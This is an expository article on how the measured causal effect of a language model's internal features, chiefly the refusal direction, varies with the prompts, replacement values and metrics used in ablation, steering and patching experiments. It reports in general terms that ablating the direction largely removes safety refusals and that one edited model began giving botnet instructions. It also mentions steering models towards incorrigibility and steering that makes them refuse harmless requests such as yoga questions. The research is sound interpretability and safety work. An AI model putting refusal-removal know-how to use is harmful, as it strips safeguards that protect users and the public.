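# How the measured causal effect of a language model's internal feature depends on the prompts used to test it

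## What does it mean to say that a feature mediates a behaviour?

A large language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those values represent and which of them affect the model's behaviour. One common method is to change some of the values while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a chat model normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but answers once researchers have erased a particular pattern from its intermediate values. Researchers then say that the pattern *mediates* refusal, meaning that it lies on the causal path from the request to the refusal.

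An experiment of this kind measures an effect, such as a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 12%, averaged over the prompts (input texts) that the researchers tested. With a different set of prompts, the measured effect of the same pattern in the same model can change, sometimes greatly.

The cause of a behaviour matters because it affects how the model behaves on new inputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of refusal. A model might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request contains something that often accompanies toxicity, such as a mention of a particular demographic group. Two such models could refuse the same test prompts, but the one that represents toxicity is much more likely to refuse the right new prompts.

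### Activations and directions

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small network (the MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

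$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. This running sum is the residual stream, and activations are the values at any point in the model. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

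A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations represent, such as the text being in French or the request being harmful. Many researchers hypothesize that models represent many features as directions. On this view, a fixed vector stands for "harmful request", and the further an activation extends along that vector, the more strongly the feature is present.

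The usual way to find a direction is simple. Researchers run the model on prompts that have the property and on prompts that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{1}|}\sum_{u \in D_{1}} x(u) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{0}|}\sum_{u \in D_{0}} x(u)$$

$D_1$ might contain harmful requests and $D_0$ harmless ones, with all activations read at the same layer and token position. The two groups together are the extraction set. The resulting "difference-in-means" vector captures everything that differs on average between the groups, intended or not, so the choice of groups is part of the vector's definition. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not. A harmful request that the model answers is grouped with the harmful requests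 in the first design and with the non-refused prompts in the second, so the two vectors may differ.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Directional ablation removes a direction from the activations. With $\hat{r}$ as the vector $r$ rescaled to length one, the operation is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that component. A component of 7 becomes 0, and so does a component of −2. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction doesn't change. Researchers often repeat this at every layer and every token so that no later layer can add the component back.

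Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by the size of its component. On a prompt where the component is already near zero, ablation barely changes the activation.

Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that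 matters for the answer.

### Refusal as the founding case

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in 13 open models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, reports that they had first used patching to look for individual components, which gave them a rough outline but little insight. They then hypothesised, more simply, that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, which triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should produce refusal.

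In Llama-3 8B Instruct, ablating the direction cut the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase ("I'm sorry", "As an AI") from 95% to 1%. A second model, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe, rated 97% of them safe before ablation and 15% after. So at least 14% of the responses after ablation contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe. The larger Llama-3 70B gave a response of this kind after ablation. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it explained that there is none. The size of the effect therefore depends on the measure of behaviour as well as on the prompts. In the 8B model, it was 94 percentage points when measured by refusal phrases and 82 when measured by safety ratings.

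Conversely, when Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at the single layer it came from, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write out a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, so ablation doesn't seem to work just by stopping the model from producing the words of a refusal. Ablation also did little general damage. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 65.8 to 65.0, though its score on TruthfulQA, which has questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell from 51.7 to 48.3.

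It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues write that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might have no simple interpretation, and they offer their work as an existence proof rather than a study of the best way to extract such a direction. Later work such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Still, the basic effect holds in newer models, and an arbitrary vector does not produce it. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that, in eight models, subtracting the model's own direction lowers refusal by 0.09 to 0.28, while random directions of the same length change it by at most 0.02.

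### From one prompt to an average

Write $Y(u)$ for the model's behaviour on prompt $u$, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and $Y_{\text{abl}}(u)$ for its behaviour on the same prompt after ablation. The per-prompt effect is the difference between them, and the mediation effect is the average of the per-prompt effects over a stated distribution of prompts $P$:

$$\Delta(u) = Y(u) - Y_{\text{abl}}(u), \qquad \mathrm{ME}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\,[\Delta(u)]$$

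Researchers estimate the second quantity with the mean over the prompts they ran. Papers usually report this mean as a fact about the model, which makes $P$ easy to forget.

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for people rather than programs. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, imagine withholding the drug from each patient but giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The average change in outcome is the natural indirect effect:

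$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\,Y_{x^*,\,Z_x(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, and $Z_x(u)$ is the value that the mediator (aspirin) would take for patient $u$ under treatment. This effect is hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. But researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without the intervention, so they can observe the effect on each prompt directly.

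Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and set only a chosen neuron to the value it takes with "man". They averaged over 2,873 prompts, made by putting 169 professions into 17 templates (fixed sentence frames with a slot to fill). Even the total effect depended heavily on the prompts. For GPT-2 small, it averaged 112 on these prompts and 0.25 on a set of pronoun puzzles, though the edit in the puzzles was also different, changing "she" to "he".

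The refusal experiments fit this scheme only approximately. The "treatment" is replacing a harmless request with a harmful one, and the mediator is the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction. Strictly, measuring an indirect effect requires setting this component to the value it would have had on the other prompt. Ablation sets it to zero, which may not be its value on any real harmless prompt. Mueller and colleagues list zero, an average over many inputs, and a value from another input as accepted alternatives, but these are different interventions and can give different results.

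The measured effect also depends on the starting prompt. An experimenter can start with a harmful prompt and remove the component, as ablation does, or start with a harmless prompt and insert it, as steering does. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two corresponding forms of patching estimate quantities that differ by an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The term "natural indirect effect" has been used for both quantities. Pearl uses it for the one that starts from the untreated case, here the harmless prompt. A later convention, which the paper follows, calls that quantity the "pure" indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the one that starts from the harmful prompt.

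### A percentage of what?

One experiment can produce several figures for a feature's effect. In an invented example, a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, but only 12 of the same 100 after the feature is ablated. Without any intervention, it also refuses 3 of 100 harmless prompts.

The mediation effect on the harmful prompts is 95 − 12 = 83 percentage points. In the simplest case 83 prompts have a per-prompt effect of 1, and the other 17 have an effect of 0: 12 that the model refuses either way and 5 that it never refused. (The totals alone cannot rule out a few prompts that went from an answer to a refusal and cancelled against others.)

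The share of refusal that the direction accounts for depends on the denominator. As a share of all refusals of harmful prompts, the effect is 83/95, or 87%. But the model also refuses a few harmless prompts, so harmfulness explains only 95 − 3 = 92 points of refusal, and the effect is 83/92, or 90%, of that. The second figure is closer to what statisticians call the proportion mediated, which is the mediation effect divided by the total effect it is meant to explain. Both figures are correct, but "the direction explains 90% of refusal" means little without the denominator. The two figures can also differ much more. If the model refused 30 of the 100 harmless prompts, the total effect would shrink to 65 points, and the same 83-point effect would be 128% of it.

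*Which Words a Model Fears* reports that inserting wording at the end of a text raised refusal, and that subtracting the direction removed between 41% and 92% of that increase, depending on the model. These percentages are shares of an increase that the experimenters produced, so they are not comparable with shares of all refusals.

Proportions also can't always be added up. Direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear systems, but they may not in others. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the example of an outcome that requires both the treatment and the mediator, so the treatment has no effect when the mediator is at zero. Similarly, if refusal needed two features at once, removing either one would abolish it, and each could be credited with 100% of the effect. A milder case appears in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence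 to Drive Behavior* (2026), where steering a model towards high confidence made it decline fewer questions. The analysis attributes 67.1% of the total effect to a shift in the model's confidence and 26.2% to a change in how confidence translates into choices. The remaining direct effect is −0.32 against a total of −0.82, or 39%, so the shares add up to roughly 132%. The paper attributes the mismatch to the nonlinear scale of its statistical model.

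Medical researchers have used the proportion mediated for longer, and they distrust it when the total effect is small. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimates a proportion of 38.1% for one liver enzyme, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. The interval is so wide because the total effect, which is the denominator, was close to zero. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of the field, notes that a large proportion can also describe an effect too small to matter. The same problems would arise with a refusal direction tested on prompts that the model rarely refuses. It is safest to report the effect in points, and then the proportion with its denominator.

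### Four kinds of prompt set

A single experiment uses several sets of prompts for different purposes, and a conclusion usually reaches beyond all of them.

| Set | Purpose | In the study by Arditi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction set | Compute the direction | 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions |
| Selection set | Choose the layer, token position or strength | 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions |
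| Evaluation set | Measure the effect | 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions |
| Target distribution | The prompts that the conclusion is about | Harmful and harmless instructions in general |

Every combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and Arditi and colleagues chose the one whose ablation left the least refusal on the 32 harmful prompts in the selection set. They also required that adding the direction produce refusal, that removing it barely change the model's output on harmless prompts, and that it come from the first 80% of layers. For Llama-3 8B, the chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32. The best of many candidates will tend to look better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones, so the evaluation needs fresh prompts, and the study made sure that no instruction appeared in more than one set.

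New prompts can still be of the same kind as the old ones. The harmless instructions in all three sets came from one collection, Alpaca. The researchers also removed harmful instructions from their validation and test data if a model did not seem likely to refuse them. This filtering is reasonable for finding a mechanism, but it leaves out the borderline requests where a deployed model's behaviour is hardest to predict.

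Changing the extraction set alone can greatly change the result. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a continuous score to measure refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech. Ablating a direction computed from harmful prompts and closely matched benign ones lowered the score by 7.10. When the researchers recomputed the direction with naturally written benign prompts, ablation lowered the score by only 1.79. They concluded that the larger drop was partly due to their matched design.

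The evaluation prompts matter at least as much. In the founding study, Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights of Llama-2 7B and tested it on 159 harmful requests. The edited model complied with 22.6% of them when given its default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message, and with 79.9% when given no system prompt. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without it. Across twelve system prompts, the compliance rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Predicting how well the edit would work on Llama-2 7B in a real product therefore requires knowing the product's system prompt.

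## Why does the estimate depend on the prompts at all?

The edited Llama-2 7B's compliance rate was 22.6% with a system prompt and 79.9% without one. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the text around the requests. An estimate can change with the prompts for several reasons. Some reflect how the model works. Others come from averaging or from the experimenter's choice of comparison, and these can change the estimate even when the model handles both sets of prompts in the same way.

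### Averages over unlike prompts

Take an invented case in which ablating a refusal direction lowers the refusal rate by 0.80 on plain requests and by 0.30 on requests that follow a long context. If plain requests make up 90% of the evaluation set, the mediation effect is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. If they make up only 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. The model is the same in both cases, and both numbers are correct. In general,

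$$\mathrm{ME}(P) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{ME}_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of prompts of kind $k$ in $P$, and $\mathrm{ME}_k$ is the average effect within that kind. The effects depend on the model, but the weights depend on whoever collected the prompts. A report that gives the effect for each kind lets readers put in other weights, such as those of a deployed product. A report that gives only the overall average does not.

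Effects on different prompts can also cancel out in the average. If a component raises refusal by 0.40 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.40 on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes refusal on every prompt.

A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, shows a milder version of this. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are units that work in parallel in the attention part of each layer. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. When they ablated everything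 outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran this test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that the percentage is systematically higher when the sentence opens with the repeated name, as in the example above, than when it opens with the other name. A test set with more sentences of one form would therefore give a different percentage. They also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, some of which score far above 100%.

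### A component's effect depends on the rest of the model

The previous section described patching as copying a component's value from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt. Researchers can also copy a corrupted value into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that these two experiments can give different results. Suppose that components A and B feed into an output that needs both of them. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A has no effect because B is still intact.

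Vaidyanathan and colleagues put this into an equation. Let $h$ be the component's output on the clean prompt and $h'$ its output on the corrupted one. Later layers also receive information that bypasses the component, through the residual stream and through other components of the same layer. Call this $r$ on the clean prompt and $r'$ on the corrupted one. The later layers turn both inputs into a measured behaviour $\Phi$, which gives four possible runs:

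| | Component has its clean value | Component has its corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | $\Phi(r,h)$ | $\Phi(r,h')$ |
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | $\Phi(r',h)$ | $\Phi(r',h')$ |

Patching the clean value into a corrupted run compares the two cells of the bottom row. The difference is the pure indirect effect (PIE). Patching the corrupted value into a clean run compares the cells of the top row, and gives what the paper calls the natural indirect effect (NIE):

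$$\mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r',h'), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h')$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves the interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = \Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h') - \Phi(r',h) + \Phi(r',h')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is the interaction between the two inputs to the later layers. If the later layers added these inputs, the interaction would be zero. If they multiplied them, it would be $(r-r')(h-h')$. For an output that is either 1 or 0, the interaction is +1 when the output needs both components and −1 when either one is enough.

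For a real transformer, the paper derives a general form:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad \delta_M = h - h', \quad \delta_B = r - r'$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later layers (their matrix of second derivatives) over the region between the four runs. Because $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are both differences between two prompts, the interaction depends on which prompts are compared and can't be a fixed property of the component. It shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations and tends to grow as the activations become more different.

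The term can be large. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, or L9H9, copies a name to the output. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, restoring its clean value in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest pure effect of any head. But its interaction was −2.281, so corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, and it ranked twelfth. Other heads change even more:

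| Head | Pure effect | Interaction | Effect measured in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |

Restoring L9H6 in a corrupted run improves the model's performance, but so does corrupting it in a clean run. L8H6 ranks 133rd by its pure effect and first by the other measure.

A negative interaction shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not that a particular head is acting as its backup. Other heads may do the same job as L9H9, in which case removing L9H9 would change little while the rest of the model is intact. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested four heads that behave like L9H9, three had about the same effect whether or not L9H9 and two related heads were ablated.

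Groups of components also interact. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but when the circuit is ablated they lower it by 1.08, favoring the wrong name.

Reporting only the pure effect and discarding the interaction would miss heads whose effect appears only when later heads can use their output. When researchers corrupt heads in a clean run, nine heads that detect and locate the repeated name all rank in the top 26. Only one of them ranks that high by its pure effect, in 19th place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the interaction as a sign that a conclusion depends on the prompts, rather than trying to remove it.

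Arditi and colleagues found large effects both when they ablated the refusal direction on harmful prompts and when they added it on harmless ones. If refusal strictly needed a second feature that harmless prompts lack, adding the direction would have failed, and if another feature were enough to cause refusal on its own, ablating the direction would have failed. The direction therefore seems to be close to a bottleneck for refusal on those prompts, but it may not be on prompts where the rest of the model is in a different state.

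### The choice of comparison prompt

A patching experiment finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that deal with the language. A component that detects that the answer must be a place would not show up in the Louvre comparison, because it does the same thing on both prompts. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results cannot be assumed to hold for prompts outside the distribution tested.

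The average in a patching study therefore runs over pairs of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define a component's importance as

$$\mathrm{ME}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,\,u')\sim P}\,[\,\Delta(u,u')\,]$$

where $P$ is now a distribution over pairs, and $\Delta(u,u')$ is the component's effect on clean prompt $u$ when its replacement value comes from comparison prompt $u'$. Two teams with the same clean prompts can get different averages because they chose different partners for them.

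Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested two common types of comparison sentence for the sentence about John and Mary. One swaps the names, so a name still repeats, and the other uses three different names. For each type, they ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with three different names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, it fell as low as 0.15 with three different names.

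These correlations compare two ways of patching under one comparison prompt, so they do not directly measure how much the results differ between the two comparison prompts. That difference is clear for one head, L5H5, which ranks second of 144 by NIE when the comparison sentence has three different names but falls outside the top 26 when the names are swapped.

Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower. Noise gave peak effects two to five times as large as swapping the subject for a similar one. On the names task, the two methods detected different sets of heads, and one head that earlier work had found helpful looked harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text doesn't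 produce. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peaks.

Later work has largely accepted this dependence. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a 2026 study of multiple-choice questions, states that the comparison prompt essentially defines the task. It uses one kind of comparison prompt that changes the symbol of the correct answer and another that changes its content. In the circuit-locating competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark pairs every test prompt with a fixed comparison prompt. This makes the entries comparable, but the results don't show whether a winning circuit would still win with other comparison prompts.

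### Replacement values come from prompts too

Ablation seems to avoid the problem, since it needs no second prompt. But it still needs something to put in the component's place. In mean ablation, this is the component's average over some reference set $Q$, so the effect depends on two distributions:

$$\mathrm{ME}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\big[\,Y(u) - Y(u;\,M \leftarrow m_Q)\,\big], \qquad m_Q = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[M(v)]$$

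The notation $M \leftarrow m_Q$ means that the experimenter sets the component $M$ to that average. As Miller and colleagues explain, this deletes information that varies across $Q$ and keeps whatever is constant across it. If every sentence in $Q$ ends just before a name, the average still carries the information that a name comes next. Setting $M$ to zero would delete that information too.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement value matters, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained, so researchers know exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the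 program. The connection counts as part of the circuit only when the test uses zeros. An earlier study had given three circuit-finding algorithms less than perfect scores on this model because they used or approximated values from other inputs, while the reference circuit assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the algorithms' method, all three scored perfectly.

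The 87% figure for the names circuit in GPT-2 small came from averages over about seven reference sentences per template. The figure rises steadily with the number of reference sentences and tends to fall when researchers use a value from one other sentence instead of an average. When they ablate individual connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median goes well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang's team might have settled on a different circuit if they had used one of these methods.

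A similar change occurs in a newer model. Méloux and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the circuit that completes a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They found 28 connections using averages and 16 using values from corrupted prompts. They report an overlap of 0.571, which is 16 divided by 28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one.

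A bad replacement value can also cause damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", or inserting misleading information. If a head normally passes on "Mary", replacing its output with that from a sentence about Alice removes "Mary" but may also insert "Alice". To limit spoofing, they search for the single constant that changes the model's predictions least. A random value chosen independently of the prompt can't do better on average, because its expected damage is an average of the damage from different constants. On the names task, for the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as replacement with a random sentence's value. Most of the damage these usual methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing.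 The best constant still depends on the prompts, because the search for it uses the same task distribution.

For refusal, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero along the direction need not mean "no refusal". Suppose the component averages 10 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones. Setting it to 0 overshoots the harmless level. They set it to the harmless average instead:

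$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x + \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the recurrent model Hermes Eagle, ordinary ablation turned the answer to a request for a botnet into strings of symbols and digits. With the corrected version, the model began to give instructions. Counting refusal phrases would score both outputs as successes. The corrected version uses an average over harmless prompts, so its effect depends on which ones are chosen. The direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that replacing refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones gives a nearly perpendicular vector, with a cosine of about 0.10.

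### Floors, ceilings and small denominators

Ablation can only remove behaviour that the prompts elicit. If a model refuses 5% of the prompts in a set, ablating the refusal direction can lower the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points, however central the direction is to refusal. Similarly, steering can't add refusals on prompts the model already refuses. Marshall and colleagues show this with two requests to Llama 3 8B, one for a botnet and one for advice on changing careers. Adding the refusal vector made the model refuse the career request but had no visible effect on the botnet request, which the model already refused.

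Researchers often test steering on prompts where it has room to have a large effect. To test steering that adds a behaviour, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that do not normally elicit that behaviour. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) studies corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The models were already so corrigible that steering them to be more so changed little, so the experiments steered them towards incorrigibility. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether a vector works at all, but their averages will tend to overstate the effect on an ordinary mix of prompts.

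The measure of behaviour can also hide an effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on simple additions, where its accuracy was 0.0%, and on copying a sequence of words, where it was 99.5%. Huang ablated the five heads that mattered most for copying, one at a time. On average, the log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.412 on copying and by about 0.27 on addition (calculated by subtraction from the reported figures). Accuracy on addition was already zero, so it couldn't fall. When accuracy is near 100%, it can still show a large loss, but it misses any fall in confidence that leaves the top answer unchanged.

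The same internal change can also produce very different changes in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. For a choice between refusing and answering, let $z$ be the logit of refusal minus the logit of answering. The probability of refusal is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If ablation lowers $z$ by 5 on every prompt, refusal falls from 95% to 12% on prompts that start at $z = 3$. On prompts that start at $z = 7$, it falls only from 99.9% to 88%. The effect is 83 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second, although ablation lowered $z$ by the same amount in both.

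Dividing by the total effect makes the estimate depend even more on the prompts when that effect is small. The survival percentage for the names circuit, for example, divides by the full model's logit difference. It came out at tens of thousands of percent on a few sentences, probably because the denominator was close to zero. The result then also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 4/4.01, or just under 100%. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 10,000%, is about 5,000%. Wang's team used the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, they got substantially higher percentages from the same runs.

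Medical estimates can be even less stable than the liver enzyme estimate in the previous section. *Association between life's crucial 9 and sarcopenia* relates a heart-health score to muscle loss. It estimates that a measure of glucose disposal mediates 48.5% of the association, with a 95% interval from −429% to 776%.

A total effect can be near zero because the input has no effect, or because the effect through the mediator and the effect around it are large but opposite. In the first case, simulations in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* show that the estimated proportion mediated is implausible. *LiMA*, which presents a method for molecular data, treats this proportion as undefined when the two effects have opposite signs and recommends looking at them separately. The same advice applies when a refusal direction raises refusal while another feature of the prompt lowers it.

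### Telling the causes apart

Suppose two teams ablate the same direction in the same model, and one reports an effect of 0.75 and the other 0.40. The easiest check is to split both evaluation sets by kind of prompt. If both teams find 0.80 on plain requests and 0.30 after a long context, their overall estimates differ only because they used different mixes of prompts.

Different baselines may explain the remaining gap between 0.80 and 0.30. If the model refuses 85% of the plain requests but only 35% of those after a long context, then ablation leaves a refusal rate of 5% in both cases. The direction would then account for nearly all the refusals in both cases, but we would still need to explain why a long context makes the model refuse less.

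The gap is harder to explain if the model refuses 85% of both kinds of prompt before ablation, but 5% of one kind and 55% of the other afterward. The logits may have started further from the threshold on some of the long prompts, which the teams can check by measuring the shift in logits directly. Alternatively, zero may be a poor replacement value for long contexts, in which case using an average over harmless prompts of similar length should narrow the gap. If the teams used patching, they should give both kinds the same type of comparison prompt and patch in both directions, because a different interaction term could produce the gap even if the pure effect is the same. Such an interaction would still be a fact about the model, but it would concern how the direction combines with everything else in the model.

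If the gap remains after these checks, something other than this direction probably sustains refusal in long contexts. The best evidence would be a second component whose ablation, added to the direction's, removes the remaining refusals after a long context but makes little difference on plain requests.

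## How much does the effect vary between prompts of the same kind?

The kind of prompt, such as a plain request or a request after a long context, explains only part of the variation in the effect. Within one kind, the same intervention can have a large effect on one prompt, no effect on another and the opposite effect on a third.

### Equal averages, different spreads

This example uses two invented directions, A and B, and five harmful requests. Before ablation, the model's logit for refusing is 1 higher than its logit for answering on each request, so it refuses all five. The table shows how much ablating each direction lowers that difference.

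| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Direction B | 8 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 of 5 |

Directions A and B both have a mediation effect of 2 logits. But ablating A turns every refusal into an answer, while ablating B does so on only two requests and makes refusal more likely on two others.

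The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses the spread relative to the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the per-prompt effects and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The CV is about 0.16 for A and 1.8 for B. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 2% of prompts have an effect of the opposite sign to the mean when the CV is 0.5, and about 16% do when it is 1.

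A CV near 0.5 can occur even when a direction works on most prompts. In the earlier invented example, ablation stopped refusal on 83 of 100 requests, and the CV is 0.45.

### The effects of single connections

Méloux and colleagues measured this spread for the edges of GPT-2 small, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They patched values from corrupted prompts into clean runs, one edge at a time, on the names task and the task of completing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. Some of this may come from the form of the sentence, since Miller and colleagues found that the order of the names matters.

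Measuring these effects exactly for all 32,491 possible edges in GPT-2 small would take about 6.5 million runs on 100 prompts, because each edge needs two runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often use an approximation called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. This assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation.

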